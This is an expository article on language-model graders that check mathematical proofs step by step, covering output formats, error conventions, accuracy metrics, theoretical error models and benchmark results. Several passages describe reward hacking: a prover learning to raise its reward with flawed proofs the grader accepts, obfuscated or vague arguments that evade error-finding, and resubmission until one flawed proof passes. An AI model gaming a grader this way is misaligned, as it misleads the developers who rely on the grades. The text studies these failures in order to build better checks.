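# First-error localization and step-level checking in graders of mathematical proofs

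## What a step-level proof grader is asked to do

A proof grader is a language model that reads a mathematical proof written in ordinary prose and judges whether it is valid. Another language model, the prover, usually writes the proof. Developers use the grades to pick the best of several attempts and to reward the prover during training. Some graders return one judgment on the whole proof, while a step-level grader must name the first step that fails or judge every step in turn. Developers who use step-level grading hope that a grader required to locate errors will accept fewer flawed proofs.

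### Why prose proofs need a grader

Many mathematics problems end in a number, which a short program can compare with the answer key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this check does not carry over to proofs. A model can reach the right number through bad reasoning or lucky errors, and a theorem often has no final number to compare. On hard problems, correct answers often come from solutions with faulty steps. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), annotators with doctoral-level training read solutions by open models of that time. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a faulty step on grade-school problems, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems.

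A program can check an argument if the argument is in a formal language such as Lean. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* that this is possible because every formal step has a single precise meaning and every lemma lists its premises, so a checker can take the lemmas one at a time. Most prose proofs have neither property. Even if the prose is first translated into Lean, a person or model still has to read it, because Lean checks only the statement it receives. As Wang, Wu and colleagues point out in *FaithSieve* (2026), the translation may drop an assumption, reverse an implication, or replace a doubtful claim with a different, provable one. An automatic theorem prover may also get from premise to conclusion by a different route that doesn't use the bad step in the original.

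### How a grade becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning the prover writes several proofs of the same theorem, the grader scores each one, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring proofs more probable. A common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in such scoring, give its central formula. Proof number $i$ in the group, with grade $r_i$, gets the advantage

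$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and the standard deviation of the group's grades, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the grader accepts two proofs out of eight (grade 1) and rejects six (grade 0). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted proof gets roughly +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If one of the two accepted proofs is flawed, it gets the same +1.73 as the valid one, and the prover becomes more likely to write that way again. A false rejection does a different kind of harm, since it pushes the prover away from a good proof. If the grader rejects all eight, the grades are equal and the group teaches nothing.

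Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a general model of the problem in which the grader never rejects a valid proof. Training maximizes $p_G + p_H$, where $p_G$ is the probability that the prover produces a valid proof and $p_H$ is the probability that it produces a flawed proof that the grader accepts. Only the sum affects the average reward, so a prover that moves from 30% valid and 10% accepted-but-flawed to 25% and 35% raises its reward from 0.40 to 0.60 while producing fewer valid proofs. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor with access only to the training record can distinguish such a run from one in which every accepted proof is valid. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes wrongly accepted answers as "attractors" of training for the same reason.

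### Four kinds of answer

Take a three-step argument about real numbers, where the problem supplies the first line:

1. $a^2 = b^2$.
2. So $a = b$.
3. Hence $a^3 = b^3$.

Step 2 is the first error, since $a = 1$ and $b = -1$ satisfy step 1 but not step 2. Graders can report this in four formats.

| Format | Output for this proof | Output for a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic verdict | Reject, or a low score | Accept, or full marks |
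| Index of the first error | 2 | "No error", often coded as −1 |
| Step-level labels | Correct, incorrect, and a label for step 3 that depends on the convention | Correct for every step |
| Quoted passage with an objection | "So $a = b$": false for $a = 1$, $b = -1$ | An empty list |

Shao and colleagues' grader scores the proof as a whole. It gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a proof with sound logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw. It writes a summary of the issues before scoring, but the prover receives only the score as reward.

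For the index, Zheng and colleagues set the task that most later work copies. Given steps $s_0, \dots, s_{n-1}$, the grader returns the position of the earliest error, or −1 if there is none. (They count from zero, so their answer for the example would be 1.)

*Hard2Verify* (2025), by Pandit, Xu and colleagues, is a benchmark of model-written competition solutions with a human label on every step. Its main task uses step-level labels. The grader explains its reasoning and then prints a yes or a no for each step. Under the all-steps rule, the proof is accepted only if every step gets a yes, and the first no marks the first error. The step labels can't be recovered from a "reject" alone, because it doesn't show where the error is.

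A grader can point to an error by quoting the proof, so the steps don't have to be numbered. The prompt that Nie, Ye and colleagues use in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) requires the grader to quote the exact text of each suspected error and explain why it invalidates the proof. A second model then reads one objection at a time and decides whether the error is real and, if so, whether it is minor or substantial. The pair $a = 1$, $b = -1$ is a good objection because it is a flaw witness, meaning something specific that a reader can verify without trusting the grader.

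A grader can be asked to locate an error even if the prover never receives the location. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Kong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trains a prover with a grader whose output includes an assessment, a list of errors and the index of the first one. The reward is +1 if all eight independent reviews find no error and −1 otherwise. The prover never learns which step was wrong, since it would get the same −1 if a review blamed step 3 instead of step 2. Asking for the location can still change how the grader reads the proof.

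All four formats also depend on what counts as an error, so two graders who agree on the mathematics can still name different first errors. Suppose the problem had said that $a$ and $b$ are positive and the proof never mentioned it. Step 2 would then be true, and a strict grader could object only that it was unjustified. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) handles such cases with separate labels for the first fatal error and for recoverable errors, which by themselves need not invalidate the proof. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, likewise separate critical errors from justification gaps, and they acknowledge that a minor gap can sometimes be seen as concise writing.

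### The steps after the error

Step 3 validly derives $a^3 = b^3$ from the false premise $a = b$. The grader has to decide whether to mark such a step correct.

Under one convention, which Pandit and colleagues instruct their annotators to follow, step 3 is incorrect because it rests on step 2. In their example, a solution claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. The addition is right, but that step still counts as incorrect. Under this convention, the labels for our proof are correct, incorrect, incorrect. The other convention judges each inference on its own, as a teacher does when giving marks for method after an arithmetic slip, so the labels are correct, incorrect, correct.

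Strict labels are right if the question is what the proof has established, because nothing that depends on step 2 has been established. But they also add many "errors" to the data that involve no new mistake, and a grader can get these right by repeating its earlier verdict. Independent labels show where the reasoning itself fails, though they mark some false statements as correct, such as $a^3 = b^3$, which fails for $a = 1$ and $b = -1$.

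Huang and Yang combine the two. After a critical error, their grader skips every step that relies on it but still checks independent parts, such as another case in a proof by cases. After a justification gap, it assumes the claim is true and continues checking.

The first error is the same under either convention, since the two can differ only on later steps. Zheng and colleagues therefore ask only for the first error, calling the correctness of later steps ambiguous. This leaves any second, unrelated mistake unreported. Giving the error as a step index also assumes that the flaw is in a particular step, but a diffuse flaw, such as a forgotten case, is not.

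### Who divides the proof into steps

A first-error index is only as informative as the division of the proof into steps. If the prover had written "Since $a^2 = b^2$, we get $a = b$ and hence $a^3 = b^3$" as a single step, every grader that rejected the proof would also have located the error perfectly, because locating an error in a one-step proof is the same as judging the whole proof.

Often the prover divides the proof into steps. Pandit and colleagues tell it to wrap each step in tags. Kong and colleagues tell it to put one independently checkable step in each paragraph, and their software splits the text at the blank lines. This takes little effort, but it means the model being graded determines how large each step is.

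Benchmark authors can divide a solution into steps after it is written. Zheng and colleagues found that some models used line breaks very often and others hardly ever, so they removed all the line breaks and had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, insert new ones. The model altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and they discarded any solution whose final answer had changed.

The grader can also divide the proof into steps itself. The system of Nie and colleagues splits the text in two and keeps splitting the pieces until it reaches a depth limit or judges a piece too small to divide. Wang and colleagues break the benchmark's steps into finer inferences, on the grounds that one written step often contains several, while Barkallah and colleagues have the grader rewrite the whole proof into modules with explicit premises and conclusions. The latter two systems must then map their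 findings back onto the original steps to be scored against human labels, and that mapping can introduce errors. For these reasons, localization scores from data with different step sizes are hard to compare.

### Measuring the mistakes

The false acceptance rate is the fraction of flawed proofs that the grader accepts, and the false rejection rate is the fraction of valid proofs that it rejects. Suppose a grader checks 20 valid proofs and 80 flawed ones, and accepts 18 of the valid proofs and 20 of the flawed ones. Its false acceptance rate is 20/80, or 25%, and its false rejection rate is 2/20, or 10%.

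Papers use different terms for the same grading outcome. A false acceptance is a false positive for Nie and colleagues, who treat valid proofs as the positive class, but a false negative for Barkallah and colleagues, who treat "contains an error" as positive.

Exact localization accuracy is the share of all proofs on which the grader either answers "no error" for a valid proof or names the first wrong step in a flawed one. If our grader names the right step in 44 of the 60 flawed proofs that it rejects, it scores (18 + 44)/100, or 62%. Its plain accuracy, which ignores location, is (18 + 60)/100, or 78%. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the first error in 350 olympiad-style proofs and measured 88.29% plain accuracy and 72.29% exact accuracy. The two measures cannot differ on valid proofs, so the 16-point gap comes entirely from 56 flawed proofs that the model rejected but for which it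 named the wrong step.

Plain accuracy misleads when valid proofs are rare. A grader that rejected all 100 proofs unread would score 80% and beat the one that got 78% by reading them. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, here (90 + 75)/2, or 82.5%. Balanced F1 takes the harmonic mean of the same two shares:

$$\text{balanced F1} = \frac{2 \times 90 \times 75}{90 + 75} \approx 81.8\%$$

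Balanced accuracy and balanced F1 differ for graders that give every proof the same verdict. A grader that accepts everything passes 100% of valid proofs and catches 0% of flawed ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50% and its balanced F1 is zero. One that rejects everything gets the same scores, while a coin toss gets 50% on both. Pandit and colleagues got results close to the accept-everything case when they asked Llama-3.3-70B for the first error. It passed 97.6% of the valid proofs and found the right step in 1.3% of the flawed ones, for a balanced accuracy of 49.4% and a balanced F1 of 2.5%. In such tasks, a flawed proof counts as caught only if the grader names the right step, so the share of flawed proofs our imaginary grader catches would drop from 75% to 55%, and its balanced F1 would drop to about 68%.

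Gupta and Joshi relate balanced accuracy to training. They show that random grader errors shrink the learning signal by the factor $J = 1 - \text{false acceptance rate} - \text{false rejection rate}$, and balanced accuracy is $(1 + J)/2$. $J$ is 0.65 for the grader above and zero for one that accepts everything. The formula no longer applies to training once the prover can learn what triggers a false acceptance.

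None of these summary scores shows what share of the accepted proofs is bad. The example grader accepts 38 proofs, and 20 of them are flawed, so more than half of its positive rewards go to flawed work although its false acceptance rate is only 25%. Nie and colleagues give the general formula. If a fraction $p$ of all proofs is valid, the number of accepted proofs for each valid one among them is

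$$1 + \frac{(1-p) \times \text{false acceptance rate}}{p \times (1 - \text{false rejection rate})}$$

With $p = 0.2$ this comes to 2.1. On harder problems, with $p = 0.02$ and the same two error rates, it rises to 14.6. A grader can always lower its false acceptance rate by rejecting more proofs overall, so Nie and colleagues cap the false rejection rate at 0%, 5% or 10% and compare how many flawed proofs each method rejects under the same cap.

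## Theory: why checking steps could help, and what it costs

If a grader answers only "accept", nobody can tell how closely it read the proof. A step-level grader has to look at every step, it can judge a step from less text than the whole proof, and when it names an error, somebody else can check whether the error is real. Each of these differences could lower false acceptance, but none is certain to, and every extra step the grader judges is another chance to reject a valid proof.

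### Attention to every step

Huang and Yang require their grader to keep a log that justifies its verdict on every step, including the correct ones. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) requires more work per step. The grader must expand each step into a detailed derivation and list what it takes from the proof, what comes from the literature and what it treats as trivial background. An error should then show up as a derivation that the grader can't finish. For the faulty step from $a^2 = b^2$ to $a = b$, the detailed version would start with $(a-b)(a+b) = 0$. To reach $a = b$, the grader would have to divide by $a + b$, but the proof never showed that $a + b$ isn't zero.

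A model required to label twenty steps can still write "correct" twenty times without checking any of them, and its reason for passing a step may only paraphrase the step. Barkallah and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini judge each step of competition solutions in a separate call that included the whole solution. Its objections were right more often than when a single call labelled all the steps, but it found fewer of the errors. Judging steps separately took six rounds, about 56 calls per solution, to find as many errors as the single call.

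### Less text per judgment

Language models tend to do worse as their input gets longer, an effect known as context rot. Barkallah and colleagues prove a theorem about how much text a grader needs if it checks a proof in pieces.

The theorem starts from a proof that someone has already rewritten as $n$ modules. Each module has premises, a conclusion and a proof of that conclusion. It names the other modules whose conclusions it uses, without circularity, and it inherits the premises of the modules that enclose it, as a lemma inherits "let $S$ be a vector space" from its section. Two constants, $L$ and $D$, must not grow with $n$: the text of a module's premises, conclusion and proof has length at most $L$, and the nesting is at most $D$ levels deep. Finally, there is a fixed procedure for checking one module, which runs in time proportional to the length of its input, and the proof passes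 only if every module passes. Under these assumptions, a Transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) of fixed size can carry out the whole check in on the order of $n$ calls, each with a context of at most

$$c \, L \, (L + D + 1)$$

where $c$ depends on the checking procedure but not on the proof.

The bound comes from counting what one call has to contain: the module itself, the premises of at most $D$ enclosing modules, and the premises and conclusions of the modules it uses. It can use at most $L$ modules, since naming each one takes at least one character. The rest of the argument follows from an earlier result that a fixed-size Transformer can simulate any given Turing machine step by step.

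These results don't establish that the verdicts are accurate. The Transformer reproduces the checking procedure's verdicts whether or not they are correct, and a procedure that passes every module without reading it satisfies all the assumptions. Barkallah and colleagues rely on studies of context rot for the empirical premise that shorter inputs lead to better verdicts. The theorem also assumes that the rewritten proof is already available, although producing it requires reading the whole original and may introduce mistakes.

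The bound is also loose for proofs of ordinary length. With $L = 500$ characters and $D = 3$, and ignoring $c$, the bound is 252,000 characters per call, far more than a whole proof of 20 such modules. It is shorter than the whole proof only above around 500 modules. In practice a module uses only a few others, and in the pseudo-formal pipeline that Barkallah and colleagues tested, the calls did not get longer as the proofs did.

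With too little context, a grader can miss an error or report one that isn't there. For example, it can't judge the step "so $a = b$" without knowing whether $a$ and $b$ are positive. When Barkallah and colleagues showed the model only the problem and a single step, it found fewer errors and its objections were less often right than when it saw the whole solution.

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical study of step-by-step graders, gives the grader the problem and all the earlier steps, and assumes that this is enough to decide whether the next step is valid. The paper notes that even a perfect grader of this kind doesn't certify that the argument makes progress towards the theorem. For example, every step can be valid in a proof that treats only even numbers when the theorem covers all integers.

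### Errors that a second reader can check

A grader can support a rejection with evidence, such as the pair $a = 1$, $b = -1$, which refutes "so $a = b$" in one line. It has no comparable evidence for an acceptance, which means only that it found no error.

Software can do part of the checking. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a fact-checking system in which code discards any quotation that doesn't appear as one continuous passage in the cited text, ignoring differences in spacing and in the style of quotation marks and dashes. The same test would catch a proof grader that objects to a sentence the proof doesn't contain, but not one that makes a mistaken objection to a sentence it does contain. For example, a grader might quote "so $a = b$" accurately and object with a counterexample that is irrelevant because the problem says that $a$ and $b$ are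 positive. The quotation would still pass the test.

A quotation can be accurate without supporting the claim it accompanies. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models answer clinical questions and back each claim with a quotation from medical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 supplied a verbatim quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. Most of the rest had partial support. Objecting to a proof is a different task, but someone still has to judge whether the quoted words support the objection.

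Huang and Yang therefore have an optional stage in which the model reviews each reported issue and deletes the mistaken ones. Sun's grader similarly reconsiders each supposed flaw, and reopens the step if the objection rests on an unstated convention of the field. Such a review can lower false rejection but not, on its own, false acceptance, because it doesn't look for errors the grader missed. If it dismisses a real error, it will raise false acceptance.

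### How errors add up over a proof

Suppose a proof has $n$ steps, exactly one of them flawed, and the grader follows the all-steps rule. It passes the flawed step with probability $m$ (the miss rate) and objects to any given valid step with probability $f$ (the false-alarm rate), and all its errors are independent. It accepts the flawed proof only if it misses the flaw and raises no false alarm on the other $n-1$ steps:

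$$\text{false acceptance} = m(1-f)^{n-1}$$

It accepts a valid proof of the same length only if it raises no false alarm on any of the $n$ steps, so

$$\text{false rejection} = 1-(1-f)^n$$

With $n = 20$, $m = 0.3$ and $f = 0.02$, the grader accepts about 20% of the flawed proofs and rejects about 33% of the valid ones. It catches the real flaw in 70% of the flawed proofs. In the remaining 10% or so it misses the flaw but raises a false alarm somewhere else, so it rejects a bad proof only for a wrong reason. The results for other lengths, with the same $m$ and $f$, are:

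| Steps | False acceptance | False rejection | Flawed proofs rejected only for a wrong reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 10% | 2% |
| 20 | 20% | 33% | 10% |
| 50 | 11% | 64% | 19% |

The grader is no better at spotting flaws in the 50-step proofs than in the 5-step ones. Its false acceptance rate falls only because it has more chances to raise a false alarm. Splitting a proof into smaller steps has the same effect if the error rates per step stay the same. A drop in false acceptance is therefore weak evidence of better error detection unless false rejection is also reported. To keep false rejection at 10% on 20-step proofs, the grader can raise only about one false alarm per 190 valid steps.

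False alarms also make localization less accurate. If the flaw is equally likely to be at any of the 20 steps, the grader's first objection is to the flawed step in about 58% of the flawed proofs, although the grader rejects 80% of them. Balcan and colleagues count placing the first error too early as a completeness mistake, because the grader has objected to a valid step. They count placing it too late as a soundness mistake, because the grader has accepted an invalid step, even if it later rejects the proof.

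They also prove that avoiding every soundness mistake can greatly increase the total number of mistakes. Their learner starts with a finite set of candidate graders, one of which is always right, and learns the true location after each guess. If it may make both kinds of mistake, the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it is on the order of ten for 1,024 candidates. For some sets of that size, a learner that may never place an error too late can be forced to make 1,023 mistakes, all of them objections to valid steps. If it may make one soundness mistake, the total for the same set falls to one. These are worst cases for a learner, not error rates of language models, but they show that allowing a few false acceptances can prevent many false rejections.

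The calculation with $m$ and $f$ assumes that a flawed proof contains at least one flawed step. If the proof omits a case but all 20 of its steps are valid, the grader accepts it 67% of the time, as often as it accepts a valid proof.

### When the errors are not independent

Whatever the correlations, false acceptance can't exceed $m$, because the grader has to miss the flaw to accept the proof. False rejection is between $f$ and $nf$, here 2% and 40%, so the 33% from the independent case is near the top of the range. If a grader is sometimes in a strict mode and raises all its false alarms in the same 2% of proofs, it rejects only 2% of valid proofs. But it also rejects fewer flawed proofs because of false alarms on their sound steps, so false acceptance rises to about 29%.

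Correlation between repeated runs matters more in practice. Huang and Yang accept a proof only if it passes five times in a row, and Kong and colleagues require eight passes. With five independent runs of the 20-step grader, false acceptance would drop from 20% to 0.04%, while false rejection would climb from 33% to 87%. If every run made the same mistakes, neither rate would change. Many graders probably fall between these two cases, missing some flaws every time and others at random. Suppose a grader always misses a fifth of all flaws and misses each of the others with probability one in eight. Its miss rate for a single run is still 30%, but repeated runs can't bring that below 20%.

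Two studies found signs of such blind spots. Sun ran a grader three times on 21 research-level proofs and got the same verdicts every time, including the same three wrong ones. Barkallah and colleagues repeated a direct review by GPT-5.5 on 16 research-level proofs. The first run found 54% of the errors that expert referees had reported, and further runs added almost nothing. On the two other benchmarks they used, repetition did uncover more errors.

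Using different models might make errors more independent. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, had open-weight models audit 105 arguments that a step-checking system had accepted. In both pairs they compared, the two models agreed about as often as chance would predict, given that each accepted most of the arguments. But low agreement doesn't help if the verdicts have little to do with whether an argument is valid, because combining them then rejects good and bad arguments alike.

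Repetition can also favour the prover. If it submits ten different flawed proofs of a theorem and each has an independent 20% chance of acceptance, there is an 89% chance that at least one is accepted. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group as *Verify to Amplify*, studies graders learned from proofs with the first error marked. Given enough of these proofs, a learner can find a grader that is accurate on further proofs from the same source. If there are a million candidate graders and one is perfect, about 370 labelled proofs are enough to find a grader with an error rate of at most 5%, with 99% confidence. But the guarantee does not cover a prover that replaces the criticized step and tries again, because its new proofs may be unlike the ones in the sample.

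### Who carries the burden of proof

Sometimes a grader can neither justify a step nor find anything wrong with it. It then needs a default rule, which is either to accept the step or to reject it. The two rules differ only in this case.

| What the grader manages to do | Accept unless an error is named | Accept only if every step is established |
|---|---|---|
| Justify the step | Step passes | Step passes |
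| Exhibit an error | Step fails | Step fails |
| Neither | Step passes | Step fails |

Suppose that a grader checking a valid step finds a justification 97% of the time, reports a nonexistent error 0.5% of the time, and otherwise can do neither. On a flawed step, it identifies the error 60% of the time, accepts a false justification 10% of the time, and can do neither the other 30%. On 20-step proofs, if the rule is to accept unless an error is named, this grader has a false acceptance rate of 36% and a false rejection rate of 10%. If the rule is to accept only when every step is established, the same grader has a false acceptance rate of 6% and a false rejection rate of 46%.

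The rule "accept unless an error is named" puts the burden on the grader, which can favour vague proofs. For example, suppose two bad proofs claim to show that $\sqrt{2} + \sqrt{3}$ is irrational. One assumes that the sum of two irrational numbers is always irrational, which $\sqrt{2} + (-\sqrt{2}) = 0$ refutes. The other says that $\sqrt{2}$ and $\sqrt{3}$ are "irrational in unrelated ways", so their sum can't be rational. The second proves no more than the first, but it makes no precise claim to refute, and its conclusion has no counterexample because the theorem is true. The same rule also favours arguments so long and tangled that nobody can find the faulty step, which is called the obfuscated-arguments problem.

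The wording of the grader's task can reduce this advantage without removing it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) has a grader choose between the earliest faulty step and the option "No step contains an error". Unjustified claims count as errors, so the grader could object to "irrational in unrelated ways". But if it judges the argument as a whole to be doubtful and can't identify a faulty step, it has to choose "no error".

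Demanding a flaw witness can therefore raise or lower false acceptance. Suppose a holistic grader rejects every doubtful proof and so catches 70 of 100 flawed ones. A new rule makes it accept any proof in which it can't exhibit a flaw, so it now accepts 20 of those 70. But searching for a witness may also expose errors in the 30 flawed proofs it used to accept. False acceptance falls from 30% to 25% if the search exposes errors in 25 of them, but rises to 45% if it exposes errors in only 5.

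Sun avoids the increase by requiring a witness for each flaw without making acceptance the default. Each step starts as open. It becomes verified when the grader completes a justification, and flawed only when the grader can point to a false statement, an invalid inference, a contradiction or a misapplied theorem. A step the grader fails to justify stays open. The grader accepts the proof only when every step is verified, and rejects it after five attempts in a row without progress. It accepted none of the 10 flawed proofs and rejected 3 of the 11 valid ones. One of those three assumed that a certain group is linear, as specialists do by convention. The grader lacked that convention and couldn't justify the steps that depended on it.

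A grader that rejects whatever it can't establish can also reject a correct proof because of its own limitations. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for students that translates each step of a prose proof into Lean and marks it as verified only if an automatic prover succeeds. A correct step could therefore stay unverified because the prover had failed, and students had to use their own knowledge of mathematics to recognize that the mistake wasn't theirs.

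Gupta and colleagues tested such strictness in a system that may decline to answer. The system rewrites a model's answer as a chain of steps and certifies it only if the whole chain passes. On 100 graduate-level science questions, attempted three times each, 87.6% of the certified answers were correct, compared with 56.3% of the model's first answers, but the system certified only 35% of attempts. Many refusals were unrelated to the reasoning. In a separate diagnostic run, 52 of the 88 problems that ran to completion failed during rewriting, before any judge saw a step. The checking used about 45,000 output tokens per question, enough to generate eight more answers. Voting among eight answers, with a threshold that also kept 35% of the questions, was correct 82.9% of the time. The sample was too small to show whether either method was more accurate.

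## Evidence from errors labelled by people

Researchers measure how often real graders miss a flaw or reject a valid step by running them on solutions in which people have already marked the errors. The first large collections covered school mathematics, competition exercises and simple puzzles. In October 2025 Pandit and colleagues added one made mostly of olympiad proofs, and several graders that had done well on the easier material did badly on it.

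### From word puzzles to competition problems

PRM800K, the dataset that accompanies *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), contains 800,000 human judgments of single steps in model-written solutions to competition exercises. Researchers mainly use it to train process reward models, which score each step of a solution. In the original experiments, training on step labels worked significantly better than training on final answers alone. The dataset is less useful for testing whether a grader can find the first error. Zheng and colleagues counted only 90 usable complete solutions in its test set. The rest stop at the first wrong step, so a grader could locate the error by always naming the last step.

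Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, built a dataset specifically to test localization. BIG-Bench Mistake has 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects that change places. None of them is a proof, and the annotators needed no expertise. In one example the model sorts four words and at the fourth step leaves "hypochlorite" out of the list, so step 4 is the first error. For four of the puzzles, at least three people checked each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. (A program did most of the labelling for the fifth.)

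GPT-4, the best of the 2023 models tested, gave the right location, or correctly reported no mistake, for only 52.9% of the solutions when it judged one step per call. When it had to write out its reasoning before each judgment, its accuracy fell to 43.4%. Across the models, accuracy on solutions without a mistake was considerably lower when they reasoned through a check of every step than when they gave a single verdict on the whole solution. Tyen and colleagues suspect the cause is that each extra call is another chance to report a mistake, which is how false alarms add up under the all-steps rule.

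Newer models do much better on the same puzzles. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o3 scored 64% on word sorting and 83–92% on the other four puzzles, where GPT-4 had scored 17–62%. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B located 51% of the word-sorting mistakes and the ordinary version 3%, but both scored 76% on arithmetic.

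ProcessBench, from December 2024, moved the test to harder mathematics, with 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from grade-school to olympiad level. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts and added up to two more until three agreed on the first error. They discarded the solutions on which no three experts agreed, about 30% of the total. Even among the olympiad-level Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts were unanimous on 80% of the correct solutions but only 48% of the flawed ones. The experts hesitated when they didn't know how to solve a problem themselves, so they received reference solutions.

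OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, was the best grader in the original tests, with an average balanced F1 of 87.9%, compared with 61.9% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's score fell from 79.2% on grade-school problems to 53.5% on Omni-MATH, while o1-mini's fell less, from 93.2% to 82.4%.

Process reward models did worse. The best published one averaged 42.1%, compared with 56.5% for a model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K from the same family of base models. They attribute much of the weakness to automatically generated labels. A common method counts a step as good if a model continuing from it often reaches the right final answer, but on hard problems flawed steps often lead to right answers too.

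### Graders that can see the solution

If graders miss errors because they can't solve the problem, giving them a reference solution should prevent most of those misses. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested this on 1,002 wrong attempts at grade-school word problems and 2,077 wrong solutions from PRM800K. Six models had to find the first error given only the problem and the attempt, then with the reference solution added, and then with a corrected version of the attempt added instead. Each model wrote the corrected version itself using the reference solution, with instructions to keep the student's method and change only what was necessary.

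For three of the models, the share of first errors located correctly in the PRM800K solutions was:

| Model | Problem and attempt | With reference solution | With corrected attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

Random guessing would score 9.5%. The reference solution helped all six models on this dataset, but the best still missed about half of the errors. One reason is that two solutions to the same problem can be hard to compare. In an example from Srivatsa and colleagues, the student takes six steps and introduces an unknown $x$, while the reference takes three steps without one. No intermediate values match until the student's fourth step. A corrected version of the student's own attempt lines up with it step by step, so the first difference shows where the mistake is.

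Qwen2.5-72B-Math was an exception because its corrections were poor. It often left the student's mistake in place and altered later steps to reach the reference answer, although it could do the same step correctly when solving the problem from scratch. More generally, whether a model could solve a problem had little to do with whether it could locate the error in someone else's attempt.

This experiment can't show whether a reference reduces false acceptance. Every attempt was wrong and the models had to pick a step, so they could neither accept a flawed solution nor reject a valid one. The six models were also older, non-reasoning models. And there is no reference for correcting a prover's attempt at a theorem that nobody has proved.

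### Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues wanted to test graders on the kind of text they would have to judge when training strong provers. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each write one solution to each of 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. After they removed unsuitable solutions, 200 remained, of which 78.5% answer open-ended questions. By their count, only about 10% of the solutions in ProcessBench do, and a grader can often judge the rest by working out the final answer independently.

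Fifty-two annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled all 1,860 steps. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it another 63, for a total of over 500 hours. Each label went through three rounds of review. The annotators had the official solutions and could use software, including language models.

The annotators had to count a step as wrong if it wasn't sufficiently supported, even if its claim was true. They had to check that the assumptions held whenever a proof invoked a theorem, and that the argument carried over whenever a proof treated a second case as similar to the first. If the proof as a whole omitted a case, they marked the error at the conclusion.

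By this standard, 780 of the steps are wrong and 158 of the 200 solutions contain at least one wrong step. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 graders. The table below gives their results for six language models that received only a prompt and no special training as graders. The last two columns give balanced F1, first for accepting or rejecting the whole solution based on the step labels, then for naming the first error directly.

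| Grader | Wrong steps caught | Flawed solutions accepted | Valid solutions rejected | F1, whole solution | F1, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 6% | 14% | 89.5% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 9% | 19% | 85.5% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62% | 20% | 12% | 83.7% | 60.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 41% | 2% | 73.4% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 80% | 2% | 33.6% | 21.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10% | 84% | 2% | 28.2% | 2.5% |

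GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions and accepted 36 of the 42 valid ones. This is a good result, though 10 of the 46 solutions it accepted were flawed. The false rejection rate is uncertain because there were only 42 valid solutions, and six rejections among them are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 28%.

Locating the error was harder than rejecting the solution. GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but when asked directly for the first error, it named the right step in only 99. Some of this difference comes from the change of prompt, because its step labels give the right location in 107. In the other 41 solutions it rejected, its first objection was to the wrong step. A wrong location matters if someone relies on it to repair the proof or to check that the grader had a good reason for rejecting it.

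A grader can pick the correct step for a bad reason. Barkallah and colleagues note that matching the labelled step is only a proxy for identifying the actual error.

### How weak graders fail

All six graders passed at least 88% of the correct steps, but the share of wrong steps they caught ranged from 10% to 79%. The weakest grader marked nearly everything correct, so it almost never rejected a valid solution.

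ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a typical case, caught 37% of the wrong steps. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. The human annotators objected, but Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the unjustified generalization. In another solution, Seed-OSS-36B accepted an argument by cases that omitted a case.

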